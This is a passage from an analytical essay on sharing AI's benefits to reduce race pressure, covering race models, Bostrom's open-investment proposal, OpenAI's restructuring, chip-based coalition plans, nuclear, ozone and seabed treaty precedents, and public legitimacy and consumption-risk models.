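Compensating the laggard with technology avoids this problem. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, and the laggard does no research of its own, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing, the laggard can resume the race with the same chance of catching up as it had at the start. This threat never weakens, so the leader keeps sharing. In return, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets tested technology without paying for research, and both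 states have fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

Whether both sides want this deal depends on the capability gap. In one of Stafford and Trager's worked examples, the deal is possible only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, it has too good a chance of winning to give up. If it is three or more behind, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather race than share.

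The leader in a race can be more willing to bargain when it knows that losing would be terrible, as long as its lead is small enough for it to worry. When Stafford and Trager cut the loss from coming second to a quarter of its former size, the laggard would accept a deal however far behind it was, but the leader no longer feared a race enough to offer one.

A moderate gap between leader and laggard isn't always necessary to prevent a race. When ordinary AI advances bring little benefit, a laggard far enough behind drops out by itself. When accidents are harmful enough, the leader will share even with a very distant laggard to stop it from experimenting. But if ordinary advances are too valuable, both sides race whatever the size of the gap. This is discouraging, since ordinary AI has become extremely valuable to companies and armies.

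Promising money can also work if discoveries come slowly, because the laggard can then expect to collect for a long time before the leader loses interest. In some cases money works where sharing technology does not. Sharing technology works better when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still a long way off. If transformative AI is close, the laggard would receive only a few discoveries before losing for good, so it would have much less reason to sign.

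The deal can survive imperfect monitoring. For some parameter values, it holds even if the leader cannot observe secret research by the laggard, because the laggard would risk an accident that exposed it and would have to pay for research it could otherwise get free. The deal can also hold if the laggard cannot observe the leader's discoveries, provided the leader shares something on a fixed schedule.

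Stafford and Trager's model leaves out what happens after someone wins. The leader compensates the laggard gradually with knowledge it cannot take back, but promises nothing about how it will behave once it has transformative AI. A laggard that expected to lose its independence if it lost the race might find older technology poor compensation. The model also leaves out war and sabotage, two of the choices that make a commitment problem so dangerous. So the deal may keep a laggard from racing in the years before a breakthrough, but it offers no way to make the winner share the gains from transformative AI itself.

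### Selling the rival a stake

Company shares are another way to give a rival something before the race is over. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that companies should develop AGI and that people and governments worldwide should be able to own shares in them. Bostrom, a philosopher and a co-author of the race model in the last section, argues that property law is older and better tested than any institution governments could invent for AGI in time. Several AI companies already have shareholders in many countries, so the proposal is partly an argument against a government takeover.

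In the fullest version, a single American company leads. Investors everywhere can buy its shares, including governments the United States regards as rivals, perhaps up to 20% per country. The American government still sets safety standards and can ban products or halt development, but it promises not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom also allows for a version with several competing companies, which is closer to the present situation.

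The shares could come in classes that carry the same right to profits but different numbers of votes. Bostrom's illustration has classes with one, ten and a thousand votes per share. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. Only citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI could buy the other two classes, and founders might hold the thousand-vote shares. Restricting who can buy those classes gives governments a reason to accept the rules, but the unequal votes can leave most shareholders with little say. If 1% of the shares carried a thousand votes each and the rest carried one, that 1% would hold about 91% of the votes.

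Bostrom argues that open investment would spread the gains more evenly than a project owned by the American public. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates that share ownership worldwide has a Gini coefficient of roughly 0.90 to 0.92. If every American owned an equal part of a national AGI project and nobody else owned any, the figure would be 0.96, because Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. Taxes on dividends and capital gains would spread the gains from shares further.

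The estimate assumes that people would own AGI shares in about the same pattern as other shares. Founders, employees and early investors hold large parts of the leading AI companies, so the true figure could well be higher. The estimate is also not much help in judging race pressure, because a government deciding whether to race will care less about inequality among the world's people than about its own stake, which would be nothing under an American national project and up to 20% under Bostrom's proposal.

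Buying shares in a rival's AI company at the market price is more like buying insurance than receiving a gift, because the country that holds them still gets some of the gains if its rival wins. But 20% may not be enough. In Tan's model from the last section, the follower needed 40% of the prize before both sides would wait, even when the disaster was fairly mild.

Bostrom concedes that shareholding on this scale is "certainly not enough" to make America's rivals abandon their own projects now. A rival might trust the United States to honour its shares and still expect it to restrict exports of the most capable AI, which would leave the rival with dividends but a weaker army. Bostrom hopes only that rivals would race less urgently or on a smaller scale, and might step back if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was likely to end in catastrophe. The case for the proposal is that a rival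 would have even stronger reasons to race against a project run by the American government, or against a company it could not invest in. That seems right, but it means open investment would slow the race only modestly.

### Would the shares survive a victory?

Shareholders depend on courts to enforce their rights, and states have seized or frozen foreigners' property when relations deteriorated badly enough. During the First World War, the United States seized the American business of the German company Bayer and sold it at auction. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. A Chinese official considering a large stake in an American AI company would surely have the 2022 freeze in mind.

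Bostrom suggests several defences against a government seizing the company. The company could hold some of its intellectual property through foreign subsidiaries, and governments could write protection for investors into treaties. If politicians, pension funds and rich families own shares, they will have a financial reason to oppose a seizure. The company could also place many of its data centres abroad, so that a government could not seize all of it.

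The most unusual defence would let several countries jointly shut down the company's American data centres. Each country would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which would run only as long as enough messages arrived. No country could stop them alone, but two-thirds of the countries together could halt them until those countries were satisfied that the United States was respecting their rights.

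Treaties and influential shareholders are useful against a government that still worries about courts, elections and its reputation, but they offer little against one with a decisive advantage. Foreign data centres and switches are more promising because they give the other countries some actual power, though that power probably weakens over time. The American government controls the land under the domestic data centres and could try to disable the switches. If advanced AI helped it build new data centres within months, losing the foreign ones would be only a temporary setback. The other shareholders would therefore have to notice the betrayal and act on it early, much as the laggard in Stafford and Trager's model must be ready to resume racing.

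These defences also create safety risks. A foreign government that seized a data centre would gain chips, and perhaps a copy of the model inside. The proposal also needs an American government strong enough to halt dangerous development but unable to take the company from its owners. But a government that can order a halt can wipe out most of the shares' value without confiscating any, and investors would struggle to tell an honest safety measure from a disguised seizure.

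The company itself might become too powerful for anyone to constrain. Its foreign shareholders would then depend on its managers to keep obeying the law. Bostrom hopes that a strong company and a strong government would check each other, which is plausible only as long as neither becomes much more powerful than the other.

### What became of OpenAI's profit cap

No AI developer has yet won anything like decisive power, so nobody has tested these arguments in full. But OpenAI promised early on to share a windfall, and later changed that promise.

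OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in, and expected to set lower limits for later investors. Everything above the limits would go to the nonprofit. If profits were enormous, this would give away a larger share of them than the Windfall Clause, whose suggested top rate was 50%.

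The cap lasted six years. In May 2025 the chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had made sense when a single AGI effort seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong competitors. On October 28, 2025 the company replaced it with ordinary shares, whose returns have no upper limit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

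An example with invented numbers shows what the nonprofit gained and lost. Suppose the old caps had entitled investors to the first $1 trillion. If the company turned out to be worth $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, whereas a 26% share gives it $130 billion. At $5 trillion, it would have received $4 trillion under the caps, compared with $1.3 trillion from its shares plus whatever the warrant adds. Without the warrant, the two arrangements break even at about $1.35 trillion.

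In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, writes that the nonprofit now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. This helps with the commitment problem, because shares the nonprofit already holds are harder to take away than a distant claim on profits. But the nonprofit gave up the most in the case of extreme success, which is the case the profit cap was meant for.

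Critics thought the OpenAI nonprofit had sold its profit rights too cheaply. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argued that the nonprofit had held most of the rights to the profits of a company worth well over $500 billion, and complained that OpenAI had not said how many shares the nonprofit could get from its warrant. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports his view that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. The right price depends heavily on how likely one thinks extreme success is, and OpenAI's own mission suggests taking that possibility seriously.

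The nonprofit Foundation kept formal control of OpenAI. It alone appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. But when the change took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so largely the same people were responsible for both humanity's share and the company's need for capital. The public had no vote on the change, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware spent nearly a year in talks with OpenAI, and Taylor says the company made several changes as a result.

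Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the New York Times, reports that the Foundation still held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares at the end of 2025. It gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at year's end. Its grants have since grown. According to a December 2026 news report on OpenAI, the Foundation approved $1 billion in the previous eight months and has paid out several hundred million of it. Taylor had announced an initial commitment of $25 billion for health research and protection against the dangers of AI.

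OpenAI changed the terms of its promise lawfully, with regulators watching, when the cap got in the way of raising money. A winner with decisive power would face far fewer obstacles to doing the same. The investors got better terms than before in the same negotiation, because OpenAI needed their money and could not impose a worse deal on them. That supports Bostrom's preference for ownership over pledges while courts still function and companies still need investors. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI filed confidential papers in June 2026 for a possible stock market listing. A listing would give many more people a legal claim on its profits, but only if they bought shares.

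## Can benefits buy other countries' agreement to safety rules?

Benefits can also serve as payment while an agreement is running. A country accepts limits on the AI it may build and lets inspectors check, and in return it receives AI services, chips or money for as long as it keeps the rules. This takes less trust than a promise to share the winnings of a race, because each side can stop delivering when the other does. (Shared technology can even make such a deal enforce itself, as in Stafford and Trager's model.)

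Whether a country keeps the rules depends on what it would lose by breaking them and how likely it is to be caught. Suppose the benefits are worth $5 billion a year to it, and obeying the rules costs it $2 billion a year. Cheating for a year saves it $2 billion. If inspectors catch it and the other members expel it, it loses a net $3 billion a year, or $30 billion over a decade. It should therefore comply if the chance of being caught is above about 7%.

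Now suppose half of the benefits come from data centres on the country's own territory. After expulsion it would still have $2.5 billion a year, and it would no longer bear the cost of the rules. Expulsion would cost it only $500 million a year, so it would gain by cheating unless the chance of detection is above 40%. If it could keep 60% of the benefits, expulsion would cost it nothing.

### Two plans for a coalition

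*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024), the best-known plan for such an exchange, proposes that the United States and its democratic allies found a group to govern AI. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits of safe systems, especially with poorer members, and keep high-risk AI from nonmembers. The benefits would compensate countries for the burden of the rules, and the controls on nonmembers would stop a country from gaining an advantage by staying out.

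The group's power would come from hardware. According to O'Keefe, the United States and its allies contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain in 2024. They could cut off any country that broke the rules, much as suppliers of enriched uranium can. Members would write common standards into their own laws, and an international body would send experts to check. Members would also assess one another, as countries already do in the international body that sets rules against money laundering.

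O'Keefe would let recipients choose among subsidised access to models, help adapting them, reserved computing power to run them, training, and cash. He warns that a country might leave and take shared chips or model weights with it, as in the example above. He also concedes that nobody yet knows how to verify compliance at an acceptable cost, and that governments may enforce the rules leniently against their own national champions. Both gaps are serious because the threat of expulsion won't deter violations that nobody can detect, or violations by the country that supplies the chips.

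In June 2026, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a more exclusive plan in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Democracies would share chips and chip-making equipment freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Members would coordinate their safety rules, defend one another, harmonise drug approvals so that new medicines spread faster, and reject the use of AI for repression. The safety rules Amodei proposes for the United States include outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that speeds up the other three.

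The plans differ most in what they would require of China. O'Keefe wants members to control catastrophic risks, which a one-party state could do without changing its political system. O'Keefe leaves open whether to admit non-democracies, but expects the agreement to be seriously weakened if China builds an independent chip industry and doesn't join. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join, but his plan's ban on AI-powered repression would require the Chinese government to give up methods of control that it presumably values. Amodei's plan is to "contain and outcompete" governments that refuse.

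### What exclusion does to a rival

Critics of such coalitions worry that exclusion will intensify the race with the country that matters most. A government that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to make its own, and it may come to see a rival's victory as a greater threat. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, this is higher enmity, which reduces safety.

But denying chips to a rival can also hold it back. Since the leader's safety in that model is the capability gap divided by enmity, exclusion helps if it increases the gap by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. In the earlier example, the gap was 0.2, enmity was 0.8, and the chance of disaster was 75%. If export controls widen the gap to 0.3 and raise enmity to 1, the chance falls to 70%. If the rival then builds its own chip industry and narrows the gap to 0.2 again, while enmity stays at 1, the chance rises to 80%.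 Controls may therefore reduce the danger now but increase it later, unless the leader uses the time well.

The race model also leaves out war. Amodei compares a country with powerful AI fighting one three years behind to Second World War marines fighting medieval swordsmen. Such a gap is a reason to stay ahead, but on Powell's account it also gives a country that expects to fall behind a reason to act before it does. A coalition would weaken this motive more by offering China some protection from attack than by offering it cheap AI.

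The United States already uses chips as a bargaining tool, though seldom for safety. At the end of the Biden administration, it issued a rule that sorted every country into one of three groups, with almost no restrictions on close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before it took effect, and pursued deals with individual countries instead. CNAS (2025) advised offering countries useful AI applications so they would feel less need for their own frontier computing power, and building data centres in the Gulf with safeguards to protect the American lead. In January 2026, Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other, according to *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026).

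So countries do accept conditions in exchange for AI, but the conditions CNAS recommends mainly protect America's lead. A government willing to guard imported chips may still refuse to let inspectors limit what it trains on them.

### The nuclear bargain

Governments have tried this kind of exchange with nuclear technology for seven decades. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", under which countries with nuclear knowledge would help others use it for energy, medicine and research. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects it.

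The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, made the exchange a general rule. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits all members to the fullest possible exchange of it. *At What Cost Perfection?*, an article on the treaty's supposed defects, notes that these countries also demanded eventual disarmament by the five recognised nuclear powers, with a ban on testing as a step towards it. They would accept inferior status in weapons but refused "double discrimination", meaning inferior status in civilian technology as well. Technology was therefore only part of what they wanted in return, and many of them complain that the nuclear powers never delivered the rest.

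Political scientists disagree about whether the civilian nuclear aid spread weapons. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) examines more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received aid were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to complete them, especially if they also faced military threats. The link held even for seemingly harmless aid, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, and Fuhrmann concludes that no nuclear aid is "proliferation-proof".

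India, for example, received a research reactor from Canada in the 1950s and heavy water for it from the United States, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in that reactor.

Another possible explanation for the statistical link is that governments already interested in a bomb look for civilian help. The journal that published Fuhrmann's article printed several responses the following year, in Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. One respondent, Matthew Kroenig, gave a narrower account of the danger in his book *Exporting the Bomb* (2010). It concentrates on "sensitive" assistance, such as bomb designs or plants for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, and finds that recipients were more likely to get nuclear weapons. France's help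 to Israel, which included a reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium, is a clear case.

Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found in 2014 that the problem extends to the IAEA's own aid. Countries that received its technical help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, were more likely to work on nuclear weapons. This raises doubts about proposals for one international body to both inspect AI and distribute its benefits, since the IAEA was supposed to be the safe way to provide nuclear aid.

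The main evidence on the other side concerns nuclear power stations. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) compared countries with a power reactor running or under construction to countries with neither.

| | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, 1954–2000 | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a weapon | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
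| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Years of weapons work in which the US imposed sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

The alarming figures in the first row don't adjust for wealth and industry, and countries that build reactors tend to have more of both. Once Miller adjusts for these, an energy programme raises the odds of starting a weapons programme by only 40%, which is too small to distinguish from chance in these data. Basic industrial capacity multiplies the odds by about seven. When Miller counts only operating reactors, countries with reactors are slightly less likely to start a weapons programme than countries without them (0.17% a year against 0.25%).

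The dataset has too few cases to rule out a moderate danger. The percentages imply only about 15 new weapons programmes, four of them in countries with an energy programme, so recoding one or two countries could change the result. Miller acknowledges the problem but notes that most of the estimated effects were small and negative. A 40% increase would also be modest in practice, raising a typical country's chance of starting a weapons programme over 20 years from about 4% to a little over 5%.

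Miller argues that energy programmes make weapons technically easier but politically harder. Foreign intelligence agencies watch reactors closely, and most countries depend on foreign suppliers for fuel. (The closer watch made American analysts less likely to miss a weapons programme, though not much more accurate, because they exaggerated nearly half of those in countries with reactors.)

Taiwan's dependence on American nuclear fuel helped persuade it to stop its nuclear weapons programme. It was building nuclear power stations at the same time, to reduce its reliance on imported oil. When officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands, most said that Taiwan had to accept them, because nuclear power would soon provide half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced similar threats from the United States and Canada. Both programmes stopped in the late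 1970s, although Taiwan secretly resumed some of the work in the 1980s. Both governments also feared losing American military protection, so the fuel supply was not the only reason they stopped.

Fuhrmann and Miller may both be largely right, because they measure different things. Fuhrmann's agreements include research reactors and training, and more than twenty of the countries that signed agreements on nuclear power never began building a power reactor. Such a country still gains knowledge that no supplier can take back. A country with working power stations gains knowledge too, but it also needs new fuel every year or two, which the supplier can withhold. Similarly, an AI supplier can cut off a subscription to a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't take back what a country learns from a course in how to train frontier models.

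### What the treaty did and what the aid did

Aid that spreads dangerous knowledge may still be worthwhile if it brings countries into a treaty that restrains them. The two effects are easy to confuse because most countries that received aid also joined the NPT.

After India's nuclear test in 1974, most major suppliers began to require recipients of nuclear aid to join nonproliferation agreements. Case studies from Harvard's Belfer Center found that offers of technology were effective in persuading countries to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu estimated in 2016 that members of the treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after accounting for the fact that countries with little interest in the bomb are more willing to sign. Together these findings support exchanging nuclear technology for restraint, though neither covers both whether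 the offers led countries to join and whether joining made them less likely to pursue weapons.

Suppose, as an invented figure, that aid raises each recipient's chance of starting a weapons programme by 40%. If every recipient joins the treaty only because of the aid, membership has to cut that chance by 29% to offset the harm. If half of them would have joined anyway, membership has to cut it by 44%. Aid to countries that would have joined without it adds danger but no restraint, and donors can rarely tell in advance which countries those are.

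*Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) finds that suppliers gave civilian nuclear help mostly for strategic reasons, with little sign that concern about proliferation guided them. The United States imposed nuclear sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s but later waived them in favor of other priorities. In 2008 it opened civilian nuclear trade with India, which had nuclear weapons and had never joined the NPT. An AI coalition would be tempted to make similar exceptions whenever a country that broke the safety rules was also a useful ally or a large customer.

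The exchange can fail badly, as it did with North Korea, which cheated and received the promised benefits late or never. Each side could point to the other's failure. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, the year the Soviet Union agreed to help it build a power reactor, but construction never began. Meanwhile, it was secretly building a reactor suited to making plutonium. Under a 1994 agreement, it froze its plutonium programme in return for two new power reactors. The consortium supplying them did not start construction until 2002 and stopped the next year, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

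A narrower exchange has worked better so far. In a 2009 agreement, the United Arab Emirates gave up making its own nuclear fuel in return for American nuclear cooperation, and Taiwan later accepted the same condition, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center. Both could buy fuel abroad and relied on the United States for much of their security, so they gave up little they needed.

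Factors other than shared benefits explain much of the limited spread of nuclear weapons. CNAS (2026) lists American security commitments alongside treaties, and a country under American protection has less need for its own bomb. Force has also played a part. The Belfer Center recounts that Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025 to stop its nuclear programme, which Iran had defended as its right under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

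The United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, also negotiated the NPT together, and each used its control of nuclear fuel to restrain its own clients. The Quincy Institute says this cooperation helped drive nuclear security for decades, and thinks that nonproliferation stalls without it. A country that the Soviet Union refused to help could not simply turn to the United States, but a country that refuses an American coalition's AI rules can turn to China. This counts against taking the NPT as a precedent for a coalition of democracies against China.

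### Ozone and the seabed

Two environmental and resource treaties of the 1980s also combined common rules with payments to poorer countries. Every country has joined one of them, but the United States still has not joined the other.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then used in refrigerators. China and India planned to make many more refrigerators and stayed out at first. In 1990 the members created a Multilateral Fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined, which they did over the next two years. The fund has since provided more than $4 billion, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

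The fund was only one reason countries joined. The protocol also gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply and required members to stop trading in the restricted chemicals with countries that stayed out. Because the fund and the trade ban came at nearly the same time, nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. But India had made money a condition of joining, so the fund probably mattered a good deal to the countries whose absence would have done the most damage.

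The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, finished in 1982, declared the minerals of the deep seabed to be the common heritage of mankind. A company that wanted to mine would have to survey two sites and give one to a new international authority. It would also have to share its revenue and sell its technology on fair terms to the authority's own mining company. President Reagan refused to sign because he objected to these rules and thought America would have too little influence over the authority's decisions.

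In 1994 governments rewrote the seabed rules, dropping the compulsory technology transfer and guaranteeing the United States a seat on the authority's council. Germany and Britain, which had also held out, then joined. President Clinton signed the new agreement, but the Senate has never approved the convention, partly because of the remaining payments and partly from a wider dislike of international authorities. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law, without the authority's approval.

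The difference is mainly in what the richest country got for its money. American officials estimated in the 1980s that, even if no other country acted, phasing out CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and save it well over a trillion dollars in the long run, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Paying other countries to join protected that gain. The United States expected its own companies to do much of the seabed mining, and the seabed treaty offered it little safety in return for sharing the proceeds.

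The costs also differed in kind. Donors to the Multilateral Fund paid for particular factories to change their equipment, and they could estimate the total. The seabed rules gave the rest of the world a claim on an industry that did not yet exist and might become enormously profitable. More than forty years later, commercial mining of the deep seabed has still not begun. A claim on future AI profits looks uncomfortably like the seabed claim.

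An AI safety agreement would share something with each treaty. An AI catastrophe, like the loss of the ozone layer, could harm everyone, so American leaders who took the danger seriously would have their own reasons to pay. But AI is also a source of wealth and military power that its owners expect to keep. Reimbursing other countries for independent testing or secure data centres would follow the ozone example. It would not settle how much to pay a country for giving up a frontier AI programme, because the country would mostly be losing power, which no fund can replace.

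Verification was also easier for ozone than it would be for AI. Scientists can measure CFCs in the air without any government's permission, but they can't detect a secret training run that way. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of a banned CFC. In 2019 other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

### When an offer is also a threat

A poorer country may see a conditional benefit more as pressure than as a gift. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested in 1969 that a threat leaves someone who refuses it worse off than they would otherwise have been, while an offer does not.

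By that test, the AI coalitions do both. A country that turns down subsidised access to a model is no worse off than before, but the coalition makes it worse off if rejecting the safety rules means it can no longer buy chips that it could buy last year. Amodei openly wants membership to become steadily more attractive and staying outside steadily less so. Supporters can reply that no country has a right to what it needs to build a technology that endangers its neighbours. That reply is persuasive for the chips needed to train a dangerous model, but much less so for the computing power a health ministry needs to read X-rays.

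Wiaterek and Snoeij go further and argue that the word "sharing" can conceal dependence, and that talk of "benefits" hides how much the profits depend on resources taken from the countries that later receive those benefits. They would rather strengthen the recipients' bargaining position, for instance through regional alliances or the market power of India, which they describe as OpenAI's second-largest market. India might use that position to demand access to frontier systems and the means to build its own. Such a deal could benefit India but reduce safety if it spread the means to build frontier AI.

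Resentment can affect safety, because a country that signs under pressure has less reason to keep the rules once the pressure eases. India never joined the NPT, and after its 1998 tests a senior Indian official, Jaswant Singh, called the system "nuclear apartheid". Pressure has sometimes worked, however. South Korea gave up its weapons programme under heavy American pressure and still has no bomb. The United States forced Taiwan to stop its renewed work in 1988, after one of Taiwan's nuclear scientists, Chang Hsien-yi, defected. Both still depend on American protection. Coercion seems to need lasting dependence and close monitoring, so it is a poor basis for AI rules if countries can find another supplier within a few years.

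Giving recipients a say can make conditions easier to accept. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the Multilateral Fund, and a decision needs a majority of each group. O'Keefe similarly wants the countries that would receive AI benefits to help design the agreement from the start. In Amodei's plan, the founding democracies would set the standards, and others would join once they were ready to meet them.

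Governments outside the coalition plans have mostly offered benefits without asking for limits. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with its first full meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. Its subjects include safe AI and help for countries that lack the capacity to use AI. However, it covers only non-military AI and cannot hand out benefits or impose rules. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has separately called for a voluntary fund of about $3 billion, much less than one leading AI company spends in a year, to help poorer countries build skills and infrastructure.

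China has made similar offers. In 2024 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Its proposals also call for AI to be safe, but they do not require countries that receive help to accept inspections or limits on their most capable systems.

An unconditional offer from one supplier weakens a conditional offer from another. The country in the opening example gained a net $3 billion a year from a coalition that gave it $5 billion of benefits and imposed $2 billion of costs. If China offered slightly worse AI, worth $4 billion a year, without any rules, the country would be better off accepting. To keep the country, the coalition would have to provide more than $6 billion of benefits a year or weaken its rules. Miller cites studies of nuclear exports that found the same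 danger, with competing suppliers lowering their standards to win customers.

The United States and China could avoid this by setting the same conditions for everyone they supply, as the United States and the Soviet Union eventually did with nuclear technology. Their talks on AI have dealt with restraint and communication rather than sharing. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries had little wish to hand that decision to AI, so neither had to offer the other anything in return. Neither government has publicly offered the other a share of AI's benefits in return for limits on frontier development, the exchange that would do most to slow the race between them.

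## Does a share in the gains make the public support safety rules?

A government can delay the release of a risky AI model only as long as voters accept the drawbacks, which might include slower access to new medicines or smaller pensions. Giving citizens a share of the gains from AI could make them more or less willing to accept these drawbacks. People who think the government treats them fairly may see its rules as legitimate, meaning rightful and worth obeying even when doing so requires sacrifice. Richer people may also be willing to give up more money for safety. But people who depend on AI profits may resist any rule that reduces those profits.

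### What makes people accept a rule

For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone about their dealings with the police and courts, and 804 of them again a year later. Interviewers also asked how often they broke six everyday laws, such as those against speeding and shoplifting, and whether they felt obliged to obey the authorities. People who thought the authorities legitimate reported breaking the law less often, even after Tyler allowed for their fear of getting caught. Their views of legitimacy depended more on whether officials had listened and been even-handed than on whether they had won their case or thought the result fair.

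If the same is true of AI, a fair hearing would do more than a payment to make people accept the rules. But most of the outcomes in Chicago were minor, such as a traffic fine, and someone who loses a career to AI may care much more about the outcome.

The political scientist Margaret Levi gives more weight to what governments deliver. In *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997), a study of military conscription in several democracies, Levi argues that people accept burdens if they think the government keeps its promises and others are doing their part. French-speaking Canadians had reason to doubt both. In 1942 the Canadian government held a vote on releasing it from a promise not to conscript men for service overseas. Nearly three-quarters of Quebec's voters refused, while large majorities in every other province agreed. In 2009 Levi, Audrey Sacks and Tyler analysed surveys from across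 Africa and found that people were more willing to defer to the police, courts and tax officials both when they thought the government was trustworthy and when they thought its procedures were fair.

These studies show correlations, and people who already like their government may judge its procedures favorably. Experiments have given mixed results. In Queensland, Australia, police followed a script designed to show fairness and respect at 30 of 60 roadside breath-testing operations, chosen at random, and drivers who heard it thought better of the police. When researchers repeated the experiment in Scotland, drivers' opinions did not improve and on some measures got worse. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the research in 2017 and found little evidence that fair treatment by itself causes people to obey the law.

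Most AI safety rules also bind companies rather than citizens, so the public affects them mainly by continuing to vote for them or not. Carbon taxes are a closer test of that, because governments have paid people dividends to make a costly rule popular. From 2019, Canada returned about 90% of the revenue from its fuel charge to residents, and most households got back more than they paid directly. Matto Mildenberger and colleagues surveyed the same Canadians before and after the charge began, and reported in 2022 that the payments had barely raised support. Many recipients underestimated what they received. The government dropped the consumer charge in April 2025.

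Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre surveyed about 3,000 people in France after the "yellow vest" protests against fuel taxes. Most rejected a carbon tax whose revenue would go equally to every adult, and most wrongly expected to lose money from it. Those who came to believe they would gain were much more likely to approve. So a dividend can win support for a rule, but only if people notice it and believe the figures, which they often don't.

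### Do richer people buy more safety?

The argument that wealth makes people more cautious depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number, γ. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value they get from an extra dollar if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2.

In *The AI Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should use an AI that makes it richer each year but might also kill everyone. Consumption *c* grows at a rate *g* while the AI runs, and each year brings a chance δ of extinction. The society can stop at any time and keep what it has gained. It should stop when

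*u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*) = *g*/δ

where *u*(*c*) is the value of a year of life at consumption *c*, and *u*′(*c*) is the value of one more unit of consumption. The left side measures how many years' worth of consumption a year of life is worth. Jones puts it at about six for Americans today. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk each year, the society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. The formula gives very different answers for different values of γ.

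| γ | Years the AI runs | Final consumption, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

At a yearly risk of 2%, the society should never switch the AI on, because the right side would be five, which is less than the six that a year of life is already worth.

*Existential Risk and Growth*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, models a society that chooses at every moment how much consumption to give up for safety. In the model, the yearly risk first rises with technology and later falls if γ is above 1 and safety spending is effective enough. Giving up a tenth of one's consumption hurts a rich person as much as a poor one when γ is 1, but less when γ is above 1, so in that case a richer society can make larger sacrifices.

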